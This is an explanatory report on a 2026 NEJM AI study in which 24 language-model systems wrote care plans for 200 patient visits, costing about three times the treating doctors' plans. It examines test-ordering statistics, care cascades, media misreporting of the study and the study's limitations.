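# Do AI chatbots recommend more medical tests than doctors order? The 2026 NEJM AI cost study and the evidence around it

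## When is a medical test worth doing?

In October 2026 the journal *NEJM AI* published a study in which 24 AI systems wrote care plans for 200 real patient visits in the United States. A care plan is the list of tests, referrals to specialists, medicines and follow-up that a doctor proposes after seeing a patient. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) reports that the tests and referrals in the AI plans came to an average of $314 a visit, against $97 for those in the plans of the doctors who had seen the patients. Both figures use the 2026 rates of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Nobody carried out the AI plans, so the $314 is the price of recommendations only.

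An AI system here means a large language model or a product built on one. A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Further training enables it to answer questions and follow written instructions, called prompts. When given a description of a patient and asked for a plan, it will write one. Some products are general-purpose, and others are built for medicine. Stanford Health Policy says doctors and patients are increasingly turning to chatbots for medical advice, but gives no figure for how many do. Swan (2026) reported in *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* that the systems can pick out unnecessary tests but have trouble where medical experts disagree.

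The extra $217 a visit could be waste, useful caution or some of each, depending on whether the added tests are worth doing. Roughly, a test is worth doing when the result could change what the doctor and patient do next, and when that change would help often enough to outweigh the cost and the harm. How often it would help depends heavily on how likely the patient was to have the disease before the test, which doctors call the pretest probability.

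### One test, a thousand people

Suppose 1,000 people take a test for a disease that 1% of them have, so 10 are ill and 990 are well. The test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it comes back positive in 90% of the people who are ill, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it comes back negative in 95% of the people who are well.

Of the ten ill people, nine test positive and one tests negative. Of the 990 well people, 5% also test positive, which is about 50 false positives. So about 59 people test positive, and only nine of them, about 15%, are ill.

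Now give the same test to 1,000 people of whom 30% are ill, perhaps because a doctor has picked out those with suggestive symptoms.

| | 1% ill beforehand | 30% ill beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people among the 1,000 | 10 | 300 |
| True positives | 9 | 270 |
| False positives | about 50 | 35 |
| Chance of illness after a positive result | about 15% | about 89% |
| Chance of illness after a negative result | about 0.1% | about 4% |

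Nothing about the test has changed between the two columns. In general, if p is the pretest probability, the chance that a positive result is right is

p × sensitivity ÷ [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)].

A quicker method is to multiply the odds of disease by the test's likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate (0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18). Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, which is 15% again. Even after a positive result on a strong test, a disease can still be unlikely if its odds were very low before the test.

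In the left-hand column, a negative result raises a person's chance of being well only from 99% to 99.9%, which is little reassurance to weigh against 50 false alarms. Much of what a doctor does before ordering a test, such as asking about symptoms and examining the patient, helps determine which column the patient belongs in.

Practitioners find this arithmetic hard. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 US primary care practitioners, most of them physicians and about half still in training. They asked how likely a person with a positive result is to have a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, if the test has perfect sensitivity and 95% specificity. The median answer was 95%, but the correct answer is 2%. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the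 test results*, based on interviews with 414 doctors in Istanbul, reports the same incorrect answer of 95% to a similar question.

The practitioners in the US survey did little better on realistic cases. For a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms and no special risk factors, they put the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 50%, while the evidence supports 3% to 9%. For a patient with a fever and cough, they put the chance of pneumonia before any X-ray at 80%, while the evidence supports 25% to 42%. Nearly all of them would prescribe antibiotics after a positive X-ray, and 72.5% would prescribe them after a negative one. For that majority, the X-ray could not have changed the decision about antibiotics, so there seems little reason to order it.

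### Stray results in blood panels

A single test for a single disease is the simplest case, but doctors often order blood tests in panels. A panel will produce abnormal results in some healthy people because the normal range for each test is set to exclude a small share of them.

Laboratories define a "normal" result by measuring a substance in a group of people without disease and taking the middle 95% of the results. This range, called the reference interval, is printed beside a patient's own number. About 5% of disease-free people fall outside it, half above and half below (Timbrell, 2024, *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*).

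The comprehensive metabolic panel, a routine blood test, covers 14 substances, including glucose, calcium and sodium, according to the Merck Manuals. If each of the 14 has a 95% chance of landing inside its range in a healthy person, and if the measurements are independent of one another, the chance that all 14 do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself 14 times, or about 49%. The chance of at least one abnormal result is therefore

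1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%.

Half of all healthy people would get at least one abnormal result on the panel. That share rises with the number of measurements. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* gives 23% for five measurements, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

The calculation assumes that the results are independent, which is its weak point. Substances in the blood tend to rise and fall together, so Timbrell treats it as an illustration. If the measurements move together, fewer than 51% of healthy people will have a stray result, but those who do will have more of them on average. The average number of stray results per panel is still 14 × 0.05 = 0.7.

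Laboratories could widen their normal ranges to include 99.9% of healthy people instead of 95%. This proposal, which Timbrell discusses, would cut the chance of at least one false abnormal result in ten tests from 40% to 1%. Timbrell still thinks 95% is the better balance, because wider ranges would also miss more people who are ill. Repeating the test can also help, since an unusually high or low result tends to be followed by one nearer the average, but the patient then needs a second blood test.

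### Cascades

That second blood test is a small example of a cascade, the chain of further tests, visits and treatments that an unexpected result sets off. Cascades are hard to measure because patients who get more tests may already be sicker, and so need more care anyway.

Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2020) dealt with this in *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* by looking only at people with no evident reason for a test. They used Medicare claims for 2014 to identify 75,275 patients aged 66 or over who came for a yearly check-up without relevant symptoms or chronic conditions. About 19% of them still had an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, or ECG), a urine test or a thyroid test. The researchers counted the follow-up tests, scans, procedures, visits and new diagnoses over the next 90 days that could plausibly have come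 from each test, then subtracted the number that similar patients had without the test.

Routine ECGs led to 6.1 extra events per 100 patients and urine tests to 5.4. Thyroid tests led to no increase. The estimate was one event fewer per 100, perhaps because a normal result prevented some later testing, or because the groups differed in ways the statistical adjustment missed. The extra follow-up cost $9.62 per patient after an ECG and $7.46 after a urine test, excluding hospital stays, which were too rare to estimate well.

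These sums are small, but they are large relative to the price of the tests. The urine test cost about $4, and the follow-up care cost nearly twice that. An ECG cost about $23, and follow-up added about 40%. Ganguli and colleagues could not make the same estimate for blood panels, which would probably produce the most stray results, because insurance claims do not show clearly enough which later care a panel triggered.

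For *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) surveyed 376 US internists (specialists in adult medicine). Of these doctors, 91% had seen a cascade uncover an important problem that they could act on, such as a cancer or a chronic disease, and 94% had seen one uncover no such problem. Cascades that found no such problem were more frequent, with 31% of the doctors seeing one at least monthly, compared with 15% for cascades that did. Most also reported harm to patients, more often worry, cost and the burden of treatment than physical injury.

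Following up fewer findings reduces false alarms but can miss serious problems. *A Just Standard* describes a comparison by UK Biobank, a large British health study, of two ways to check the research scans of 1,000 healthy volunteers. When a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading scans) reviewed every scan, 179 people had an unexpected finding, of which 21 proved serious and 158 were false alarms. When the staff who took the scans passed on only the ones that worried them, false alarms fell to 13, but the staff missed 16 of the 21 serious findings.

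### Low-value care and Choosing Wisely

Researchers call a test or treatment low-value care when its expected benefit to the patient does not justify its harm or cost. Whether a test is low-value depends on the situation, since an ECG is pointless at a healthy person's check-up but essential for someone with chest pain.

Estimates of how much medical care is low-value vary widely. *Trends in Low-Value Health Service Use and Spending* puts it at 10% to 20% of health spending. Levinson and Leis (2022), in *Improving healthcare value*, cite estimates that up to 30% of care is wasteful. *Perspectives on low-value care and barriers to de-implementation among primary care physicians* cites a 2014 survey in which US doctors thought 21% of care was unnecessary. It also cites an estimate that overtreatment makes up only about 2.5% of US health costs, and acknowledges that the exact extent of low-value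 care may be impossible to establish. The estimates probably vary more because they count different things than because some are less accurate.

The best-known attempt to reduce such care is Choosing Wisely, a campaign by the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) Foundation. It began in 2012, when nine medical societies named 45 tests and treatments that were common in their fields but lacked strong evidence. More than 80 societies had contributed by 2023, according to the ABIM Foundation's *Choosing Wisely*, and the idea spread to over 30 countries. ABIM has since ended the American campaign, but others continue abroad.

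Publishing the Choosing Wisely recommendations does not do much by itself, but a hospital that sets out to act on them can get results. *Trends in Low-Value Health Service Use and Spending* found that, among more than 21 million Medicare patients, the share who received at least one of 32 low-value services fell only marginally between 2014 and 2018. *Variability and Costs of Low-Value Preoperative Testing for Cataract Surgery* looked at 69,070 cataract operations in the US health system for military veterans and found that almost half followed at least one low-value test, despite Choosing Wisely guidance on that operation. Wolfson, writing for the foundation in *Choosing Wisely*, points to a 2021 review of projects in which health systems used the recommendations to reduce low-value services.

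Levinson and Leis add that the societies' lists favoured "easy wins". They argue that most unnecessary care is hard to separate from appropriate care, and that a list of things to avoid is of limited help in those cases because someone has to judge the individual patient.

### Defensive medicine

Doctors sometimes choose tests, referrals or treatments mainly to protect themselves from blame or a lawsuit, a practice called defensive medicine. It can also mean avoiding risky patients and procedures, but this report is about extra testing. Borgan, Romeus and colleagues (2020) note in *Internal Medicine Residents and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* that malpractice claims tend to punish doctors for what they failed to do. This gives doctors a reason to order more tests rather than fewer.

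*The practice of defensive medicine among hospital doctors in the United Kingdom* (Ortashi, Virdee and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 204 doctors at three hospitals. Some form of defensive practice was reported by 78%, with 59% reporting that they ordered unnecessary tests and 55% that they made unnecessary referrals. These doctors worked in the National Health Service, which has paid for its hospital doctors' negligence claims since 1990, so fear of paying personally can hardly be the whole explanation. Only 14% thought they worked in a blame-free culture. In the survey of US internists about cascades, 31% of those who had followed up an unexpected finding gave worry about being sued as one of their reasons.

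But surveys of this kind count doctors, so a doctor who orders one needless scan a year counts the same as one who orders a needless scan every day. A study of three hospital medicine services by Rothberg and colleagues, cited by Borgan and colleagues, is more useful because it looked at actual orders. It found that 28% of doctors' orders, and 13% of costs, were at least partly defensive. But an order could count as partly defensive even if the doctor would have placed it anyway, so 13% is better read as an upper limit on what those services could have saved by cutting defensive orders than as an estimate of waste.

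Older national estimates of the cost of defensive medicine differ widely. Borgan and colleagues cite one from 1984 of $37 billion a year, or 14% of US health costs, and another from 1994 of $41 billion over five years, or about $8 billion a year. The cost is hard to measure because it depends on the doctor's motive. Two doctors can order the same scan for the same patient, one from fear and one from clinical doubt, and the bills will look identical. Ortashi and colleagues suspect the cost is very high but concede that it is difficult to estimate.

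### Waiting as a decision

In general practice, a plan without tests is often deliberate. Most consultations end without a definite diagnosis, and many complaints clear up by themselves, so doctors use what *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up* calls the "test of time", in which they wait to see whether the symptoms fade or develop. Waiting changes the numbers in the worked example because people who recover no longer need the test. The people who still have symptoms are more likely to be ill, so a positive result is more likely to be correct.

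In *The effect of watchful waiting compared to immediate test ordering instructions* (2012), Dutch researchers van Bokhoven, Koch and colleagues studied 498 patients with fatigue, stomach trouble, itching or similar complaints that the doctor could not explain after an examination. By a rough estimate, fewer than 5% of such patients have a physical disease. The researchers randomly assigned practices either to order blood tests at once or to wait four weeks. Doctors told to wait did so with about 85% of their patients. Few patients came back after the four weeks, and only six from the waiting groups had tests then.

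*Influence of Watchful Waiting on Satisfaction and Anxiety Among Patients Seeking Care* (van Bokhoven, Koch and colleagues, 2009) found no significant difference in satisfaction or anxiety after the visit between patients who had blood drawn and those sent home without a test. The researchers had expected patients to resent being sent home without one, but feeling taken seriously mattered much more to patients than having blood drawn.

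The trial excluded every patient whose symptoms alarmed the doctor, so it supports waiting only when the doctor already thinks serious illness is unlikely. These two papers also did not measure how many diagnoses were delayed by waiting. Waiting is safe only if the doctor tells the patient what to expect, which signs would mean that the doctor was wrong, and what to do if they appear. British doctors call this safety-netting. *Identifying opportunities for shared decision-making through patients' and physicians' perceptions*, an analysis of malpractice claims in general practice, includes cases in which safety-netting failed. The doctors defended the decision to wait by saying that there had been no alarm signs. The patients complained that follow-up was insufficient, and some had never heard which symptoms meant they should come back.

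## What did the study do, and what did it find?

Dvir Aran, an associate professor at the Technion in Israel and a former postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, led the study. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert, a professor at Stanford Health Policy, was a co-author. The first reports on the study appeared by 26 October 2026, and many more followed in November. Several reports got details wrong in ways that change what the $314 means.

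### The notes and the systems

All 200 visits came from MTSamples, a public collection of transcribed notes by practising clinicians, according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026). Some of the notes record outpatient appointments, and the others record emergency department visits. They contain no names or other details that would identify the patients.

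A note of this kind usually begins with the patient's complaint, history and examination, and ends with the doctor's assessment and plan. This layout makes the experiment possible because the first part can be given to an AI system as a question, and the last part is one doctor's answer to it.

Because the notes are public, other researchers can repeat the work. But companies train language models on public text, so some of the systems may have had these notes, including the doctors' plans, in their training data. If so, that probably made the gap smaller, because a system that had memorised a doctor's plan would tend to recommend something closer to it.

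The researchers tested 20 general-purpose systems and four built for medicine. The $314 average covers only the general-purpose systems, though Stanford Health Policy's article gives the figure without separating the two groups. Neither Stanford Health Policy nor TechTarget names individual systems, so their readers cannot look up the one they use. With 200 notes each, the 24 systems would produce 4,800 plans, compared with 200 by doctors.

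Accounts differ on what the systems received. According to Stanford Health Policy, each system reviewed the patient's presenting information and wrote its own plan, which the researchers then compared with the doctor's documented plan. This version comes from a co-author's own institution, and it is the only one under which the comparison makes much sense. TechTarget says each system received "the notes", which could be read as including the doctor's plan. In that case, the systems would have been editing a plan, and longer lists would be no surprise.

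So the input was a doctor's description of a patient. A patient would describe the same problem differently and might get different advice. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on mental health cases, with each case written from the point of view of a clinician, a relative and the person affected. Many models gave the clinician advice resembling a colleague's consultation, and gave the other two simpler, more hedged advice. The comparison is imperfect because the clinician's version always named the diagnosis and the other versions often did not. Still, the result is a reason to treat the $314 as the cost of what AI systems suggest when given clinical notes, and to be wary of applying it to patients who ask on their own behalf.

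### From a written plan to a price

The care plans were written in prose, so the researchers had to turn each one into a list of specific tests, referrals and medicines before they could calculate costs. They used other language models to do this for both the doctors' plans and the AI plans. Then they priced every test and referral at its 2026 Medicare rate and added up the total for each visit.

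An invented example shows how this works and where it could go wrong. A 45-year-old man has had a cough for five days. His doctor recommends fluids, rest and a return visit in two weeks if he is no better. An AI system recommends a chest X-ray, a complete blood count and a metabolic panel, with a referral to a lung specialist if the cough lasts more than eight weeks. The doctor's plan is priced at $0 because it contains no tests or referrals. The AI plan contains three tests and perhaps one referral.

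The "perhaps" matters because most coughs clear up within eight weeks, so a doctor who followed the AI plan exactly would usually not make that referral. Any extraction method needs a rule for conditional recommendations. Flathers and colleagues, who also used a language model to extract recommendations from free text, counted them. If the cost study used a similar rule, the $314 includes some care that would rarely be given even if doctors followed the plan exactly. The same rule would apply to the doctors' plans, but a busy doctor's note probably contains fewer conditional recommendations than a chatbot's answer, so the effect would not cancel out.

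Researchers also need to check a language model's extractions against human coding. Flathers and colleagues had two human coders review each of 300 responses, but warned that their checking procedure probably made the extraction look more accurate than it was. The model they used for extraction was also one of the 41 they tested. TechTarget describes the extraction models in the cost study as independent, which at least suggests that no system extracted data from its own plans.

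Medicare rates are a sensible choice because they price both sides' tests from the same list, so a plan can't look expensive merely because the patient went to an expensive hospital. But they aren't what these patients or their insurers paid, and the prices are from 2026 while the notes describe past visits. *MedAction* (2026), a paper on training AI systems to diagnose patients over several rounds of testing, also prices tests from Medicare fee schedules, and calls such estimates "directional" because real costs vary between institutions, countries and insurance plans. The three systems it prices ordered tests costing about $840 to $1,160 a case, but on 100 hard diagnostic cases, so those figures don't show whether $314 is a lot for an ordinary visit. The relevant comparison in the cost study is the doctors' $97 for the same 200 patients.

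The researchers priced only tests and referrals, so the $97 and the $314 both leave out the fee for the visit itself. They also leave out the cost of new medicines, which the researchers counted but did not price.

### Where the extra money comes from

*AI Medical Suggestions Cost Triple Human Doctors*, by the physician Yusuf Yesil (2026), gives the fullest breakdown of the cost difference: $105 a visit for extra tests and $111 for extra referrals. TechTarget reports the cost of tests for both the chatbots and the doctors, and subtracting these from the totals gives the cost of referrals for each.

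| Average per visit | Doctors' plans | General-purpose AI plans | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | $71 | $176 | $105 | 2.5 |
| Referrals (by subtraction) | about $26 | about $138 | about $111 | about 5 |
| Tests and referrals | $97 | $314 | about $216 | 3.2 |
| New medicines (number, not priced) | 0.59 | 1.14 | 0.55 | 1.9 |

The rounded totals differ by $217, and the reported gap is $216, because the researchers rounded at the end.

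The familiar "three times as much" therefore describes tests and referrals together. Tests alone cost about two and a half times as much in the AI plans as in the doctors' plans. Referrals cost about five times as much, but from a low base. The doctors referred so few patients that specialists made up only about a quarter of the cost of their plans, compared with 44% in the AI plans. TechTarget reported that the systems recommended prescriptions and referrals "two to five times more than physicians", which is consistent with the figure for medicines if "two" refers to medicines and "five" to referrals.

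Specialist referrals account for slightly more than half of the extra cost of the AI plans, though much of the coverage is about tests. If the AI plans had included the same tests as the doctors' plans and differed only in referrals, they would still have cost about $208 a visit, more than twice the doctors' $97.

The split between tests and referrals also shows how much the result depends on Medicare's prices. If another insurer paid twice the Medicare rate for everything, the gap would double to $432 and the ratio would stay at 3.2. The ratio changes only if test and referral prices differ from Medicare's by different factors. If only referral prices doubled, the AI plans would cost $452 and the doctors' plans $123, a ratio of 3.7. If only test prices doubled, the totals would be $490 and $168, a ratio of 2.9. The AI plans remain much more expensive under any reasonable price list, and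 the ratio is safer to apply to another country or insurer than the dollar amount.

Leaving out medicines probably makes the cost gap too small. Doctors prescribed an average of 0.59 new medicines per visit, while a typical general-purpose system proposed 1.14 for the same patients. Over 200 visits, that is 118 versus 228, a difference of about 110. The added cost could be trivial or large, depending on whether the medicines were cheap generic tablets or new branded drugs.

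### The spread between systems

The average cost of a plan ranged from $209 to $599, depending on the AI system. Measured by price, the systems recommended about two to six times as much care as the doctors did.

The $599 system raises the overall average only slightly. The 20 averages add up to 20 × $314 = $6,280, so without that system the other 19 average about $299, which is still 3.1 times the doctors' cost.

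The four medical systems' recommendations cost 2.7 to 3.5 times as much as the doctors' orders, or roughly $260 to $340 a visit. All four fell within the range of the general-purpose systems, on both sides of the general-purpose average. Stanford Health Policy reports that the medical systems were no more restrained than the general-purpose ones. Four systems are too few to establish how medical products in general would perform, but these results don't support the idea that a specialised product solves the problem.

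The choice of system matters a lot, since the cheapest and most expensive systems differed by $390 a visit, more than the $217 gap between the average system and the doctors. For all these figures, the researchers had not asked the systems to keep costs down. When they did, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

### The visits where doctors ordered nothing

In 133 of the 200 visits (66.5%), the doctor's plan included no diagnostic tests. The doctors' average of $71 per visit for tests includes those visits. In the 67 visits where they did order tests, the average was about $212.

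According to TechTarget, the extra tests the AI systems recommended were concentrated in the 133 visits where doctors ordered none. Every system added tests in some of these visits, ranging from 45% of them (about 60) to 79% (about 105).

The same range implies that the system that added tests least often proposed none for about 73 of the 133 patients, and the one that added them most often proposed none for about 28. A system that recommended blood tests to everybody would have scored 100%, so these systems did distinguish between patients to some degree, but their threshold for testing was much lower than the doctors'.

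Several accounts lose this distinction. Stanford Health Policy writes that in the visits where the doctor ordered no tests, "every AI system recommended testing". That is true if it means that each system did so at least some of the time, but a reader could easily take it to mean that all 24 systems recommended tests in all 133 visits. The range of 45% to 79% rules out this second reading, yet some writers adopted it. Yesil writes that every system suggested tests "on those exact visits". *Нейросети советуют больше анализов, чем врачи. В чём подвох?* ("Neural networks advise more tests than doctors. What's the catch?"), a 2026 article on the Russian technology site Hi-News.ru, likewise says that all 24 proposed examinations where the doctors had ordered none.

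Stanford Health Policy says the biggest driver of the difference was testing in visits where the doctor had ordered none, and Goldhaber-Fiebert says the added cost was "chiefly" due to it. That explanation fits the extra tests better than the extra cost. Extra tests across all visits came to $105 of the $216, so testing where the doctor had ordered none can explain at most about 49% of the extra cost, unless referrals that the systems made in the same visits are also counted. It may well still be the largest single cause, since the referrals could have many different causes.

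If the whole $105 came from the 133 visits without tests, it would amount to about $158 for each of them. That is a real change in care for a patient whose doctor saw no reason to test. The doctor may have been using the "test of time", and the AI plan would replace that waiting with a blood draw.

### The usual panel

Much of what the systems added was routine blood work. TechTarget describes the most common additions as a five-part reflexive screening panel, meaning tests that the systems proposed more or less automatically.

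| Test | What it measures | What doctors mainly look for |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | Red cells, white cells, platelets and haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen | Anaemia, infection, some blood diseases |
| Comprehensive metabolic panel | 14 substances, including glucose, salts and markers of kidney and liver function | Kidney or liver trouble, disturbed salt levels |
| Haemoglobin A1c (HbA1c) | The share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects blood sugar over the past two to three months | Diabetes |
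| Thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) | A hormone from the pituitary gland that controls the thyroid | An overactive or underactive thyroid |
| Lipid panel | Cholesterol and other fats in the blood | Risk of heart disease and stroke |

The same five tests kept coming up for patients with different complaints, which makes the list look like a habit. Any of them can be a good test for the right patient. A blood count makes sense for someone who is pale and exhausted, and TSH makes sense for someone with unexplained weight gain who always feels cold. But HbA1c and cholesterol change slowly and bear mostly on long-term risk, so neither result would change what a doctor does that day for a sprained ankle or a sore throat.

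Chatbots could still help such a person by noticing a missed screening, for example if nobody had checked for diabetes or high cholesterol in years. By the study's count, nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed guidelines in proposing something that the doctor had left out.

This panel includes at least 20 measurements that could produce a stray result: 14 from the metabolic panel, at least five from a basic blood count, and one from TSH. If 20 measurements were independent, about 64% of healthy people would have at least one stray result. This count leaves out HbA1c and cholesterol because doctors usually judge them against fixed thresholds for diagnosis or treatment. Even so, a doctor who ordered the whole panel for a few hundred healthy people would have many stray results to explain. The $314 does not include any cascades that those results might set off.

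These five tests are also cheap by the standards of medical care. The blood panel is the most common addition, but not necessarily the most expensive. Tests averaged $176 a visit even though some plans included none, so the systems were probably also recommending scans or other expensive tests for some patients.

### What the reports got wrong

"Tests and referrals recommended by AI systems would cost 3.2 times as much at Medicare rates" is a clumsy headline, so writers shortened it. Some of the shorter versions are false, and they account for many of the mistakes in the coverage.

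One common change was to replace "tests and referrals" with "treatment". Pkhakadze (2026), in *AI recommends vastly more expensive treatment than physicians, analysis suggests*, says that AI systems suggest tests and treatment plans more than three times as expensive as those of doctors. But the main treatment in most outpatient plans is medicine, and the study did not price medicines. The AI plans contained nearly twice as many new medicines, so treatment based on AI advice might well cost more, but the study did not measure how much more. Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, correctly applies the 3.2 figure to diagnostic tests and referrals.

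Other writers described the recommendations as spending. *AI Models Recommend Triple the Medical Costs* (Yesil, 2026), the earliest of these reports, says that AI models "spend" about three times more than doctors. The AI systems ordered nothing for these patients, whose visits were already over. The article also explains the extra tests as an effort "to mitigate liability", but the researchers only counted and priced what was in the plans, which can't show why the AI models recommended it. The researchers were more careful, writing that AI-recommended care "parallels human defensive medicine", which could be true even if the AI recommendations had nothing to do with fear of a lawsuit.

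Yesil's later article, which has the detailed breakdown, contains a different kind of error. Its closing list of findings attributes the whole $216 to diagnostic orders, but a few paragraphs earlier the article divides that sum between tests and referrals. Someone who read only the list would think the systems had recommended twice as much extra testing as they did.

*AI Care Plans Triple Routine Visit Costs* (Yesil, 2026) applies the tripling to the whole visit in its title, although the line beneath correctly refers to testing and referrals. The fee for seeing the doctor would be the same under either plan, so including it lowers the ratio. If the fee were $100, for example, the totals would be $414 for the AI plan and $197 for the doctor's, making the AI plan about 2.1 times as expensive. The difference would still be $217, which is a good reason to quote it alongside the ratio.

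Hi-News.ru makes a mistake about the 24 systems, but it explains the cost figures more clearly than most. It says that they are calculated costs, not patients' bills, that they leave out medicines, and that nobody can yet say that AI triples the cost of treatment. Flathers and colleagues, who cite the study in a November paper, are just as precise when they refer to the cost of "model-recommended care".

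## Does the comparison show that the extra tests were unnecessary?

By itself, the comparison shows only that the AI systems recommended more than the treating physicians did. Calling the difference waste would also require evidence that the patients did not need the extra care. Hi-News.ru points out that doctors can order too few tests as well, so some of the additional tests may have been needed.

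Aran, a co-author of the study, told Stanford Health Policy that he wanted systems that "know what is enough" and warned of "defensive medicine at scale". He was assuming that the doctors' plans were roughly enough. But the paper says its findings "do not argue against clinical AI", and it reports that some of the extra advice was good.

### The plans that caught something

According to TechTarget, the study noted that nearly a fifth of AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included tests or other orders that the doctor had omitted. TechTarget gives this as a share of plans, not of added orders, and does not say who judged the plans or which guidelines they used.

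The share of plans with a useful addition can be much larger than the share of additions that are useful. If 100 AI plans each add four items to the doctor's plan, there are 400 added items. If 20 of those plans contain one added item that the doctor should have ordered, 20 of the 400 items, or 5%, are useful. Reading "a fifth of plans" as "a fifth of the extra tests" would put the number of useful items at 80, four times too high.

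The other four-fifths of the plans were not necessarily wasteful, because guidelines do not cover every complaint and a test can be reasonable even if no guideline recommends it. The successful plans may also have included unnecessary tests, since a plan could catch one omission and still add three pointless blood tests.

If nearly a fifth of the AI plans contained a useful catch, and doctors carried out every plan in full, the extra care would cost at least 5 × $217, or about $1,100, for each plan with a useful catch. That would be cheap for finding a cancer early but expensive for a cholesterol test that could have waited until the next visit. Neither TechTarget nor Stanford Health Policy describes what the systems caught, so it is hard to know which example is closer to the typical catch.

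The NEJM AI study argues that nobody should carry out the plans in full. It says that the clinician who has seen the patient must decide what to order, and that using the systems without that clinician "could carry the full excess we measured". A doctor who could pick out the one good suggestion would get the benefit for much less than $1,100, but a comparison of written plans can't test whether doctors can do that.

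### What the doctor knew and the system did not

The AI system had only a description of a patient whom the doctor saw in person. Doctors raised a similar objection to utilization review, in which US insurers used computer algorithms to decide whether to pay for a patient's treatment. Dranove and Garthwaite (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Evolution of the Health Care Value Chain*, note that those algorithms lacked information such as how the patient sounded, how they had responded to earlier treatment, whether they took their medicines and whether they had support at home. Such an algorithm can work out what care usually suits patients with the same recorded characteristics, but the doctor also knows how a particular patient differs from the others.

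This probably widened the gap. A doctor who can see that a patient with a headache is comfortable and alert has less reason to order a scan than somebody who only reads "headache, three days". But the missing information doesn't make the extra tests any more necessary. With only the note to go on, a system could reasonably recommend a scan that the patient doesn't need.

However, the way doctors write notes should make the system's plan more like the doctor's. Doctors usually write a note once they have formed an opinion, so they tend to record the facts that support it. A doctor who has decided that a cough is harmless, for example, will write down the clear lungs and the normal temperature. The system then gets a description that already favours the doctor's plan.

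It would have helped to have a second group of doctors plan care from the same notes without meeting the patients, but the published accounts describe no such group. If those doctors' plans had come to $250 a visit, most of the gap would be due to missing information; at $100, it would be due to the AI systems.

### Orders missing from the notes

Doctors do not always include every test they order in the written plan, which makes them appear to order fewer tests than they did. Some enter a blood test in the clinic's ordering system and leave it out of the plan. In an emergency department, a doctor may already have several test results when writing the plan, so those tests would be listed among the findings and not counted in the plan's price.

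In the 67 visits where the doctor's plan included tests, the tests cost about $212 per visit on average. The table shows how much it would matter if doctors also ordered $212 worth of tests in some of the 133 visits where their plans included none.

| Share of the 133 visits with unrecorded tests | Doctors' average for all 200 visits | AI average ÷ doctors' average |
|---|---|---|
| None | $97 | 3.2 |
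| A quarter | $132 | 2.4 |
| Half | $167 | 1.9 |
| Three-quarters | $203 | 1.5 |
| All | $238 | 1.3 |

The gap in tests disappears at about three-quarters, or 99 visits. It seems unlikely that doctors left out that many orders, but a quarter is possible, and that would reduce "three times as much" to less than two and a half times. The $111 gap in referrals would remain in every row, unless doctors left referrals out of their notes too.

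### A request that invites a list

The researchers asked each system to write a plan. A doctor writes a plan partly as a reminder and can leave out anything obvious. A chatbot can't add anything at a later visit, and it may treat a request for a plan as a request for everything that could belong in one. This would make the AI plans more expensive even if the systems were quite good at identifying which items mattered most.

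Results with other wordings suggest that this effect is large. Yesil reports that asking for plans that were parsimonious but safe brought the average cost down to 1.4 times the doctors' level, or about $136 a visit. That change in wording removed roughly four-fifths of the $217 gap, so it would be odd to treat the full $217 as the systems' estimate of what these patients needed. The lower cost doesn't show whether the systems dropped the right items.

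The language models that turned the plans into lists of orders may also have added to the gap. Chatbots tend to write out each test's full name, often as a separate item, while doctors use abbreviations and half-sentences. If a model missed some of this shorthand, the doctors' plans would look cheaper than they were. It could also make them look more expensive by counting a test the doctor had already done as a new order. Vague advice such as "consider basic labs" could be counted as one blood test or five. Using separate models for this step does not prevent mistakes that all language models are prone to make.

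### Old notes, standard prices and new models

The notes come from a public collection, and neither Stanford Health Policy nor TechTarget gives their dates. If the notes are old, the gap could be wider because the AI systems would have learned from newer guidelines than the doctors had. For example, the American Diabetes Association first recommended HbA1c for diagnosing diabetes in 2010. A doctor who left it out of an earlier note was following the standards of the time, but an AI system that proposed it would seem to have caught an omission. Some systems may also have been trained on the notes, which would tend to narrow the gap.

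The collection was not selected to represent an ordinary clinic's patients, and the mix of visits affects the average cost of the extra tests. Doctors ordered no tests in two-thirds of the visits in this sample. If all the extra testing fell in those visits, it cost about $158 for each of them. At that rate, the average over all visits would be $79 in a clinic where such visits made up half the total and $126 where they made up 80%, compared with $105 in this sample.

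Private insurers usually pay more than Medicare, so using their prices would widen the gap in dollars, but it wouldn't show whether patients needed the extra care.

Companies have also released newer models since the researchers ran the study. Whether these would recommend more or fewer tests is hard to predict, because greater medical knowledge could help a system rule diseases out or think of more diseases to test for. But all 24 systems in the study, including the four built for medicine, recommended costlier care than the doctors did, so a new model that matched the doctors without special instructions would be an exception.

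### No patients to follow

The most serious gap in the evidence is that the study has no patient outcomes. The researchers could not have added them later because the notes contain nothing that would identify the patients. Perhaps one of the 133 people who went home without a test had a cancer that a blood count would have hinted at, or perhaps none did. Knowing this could strengthen or weaken the case for the extra tests.

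Outcomes can mislead too. A study of liver cancer compared the treatments that language models recommended with those patients actually received. In advanced disease, patients whose treatment agreed more closely with the models' advice survived for a shorter time, according to ecancer's *LLM treatment advice agrees with physician recommendations in early stage HCC*. This could be misread as evidence that the models' advice was harmful.

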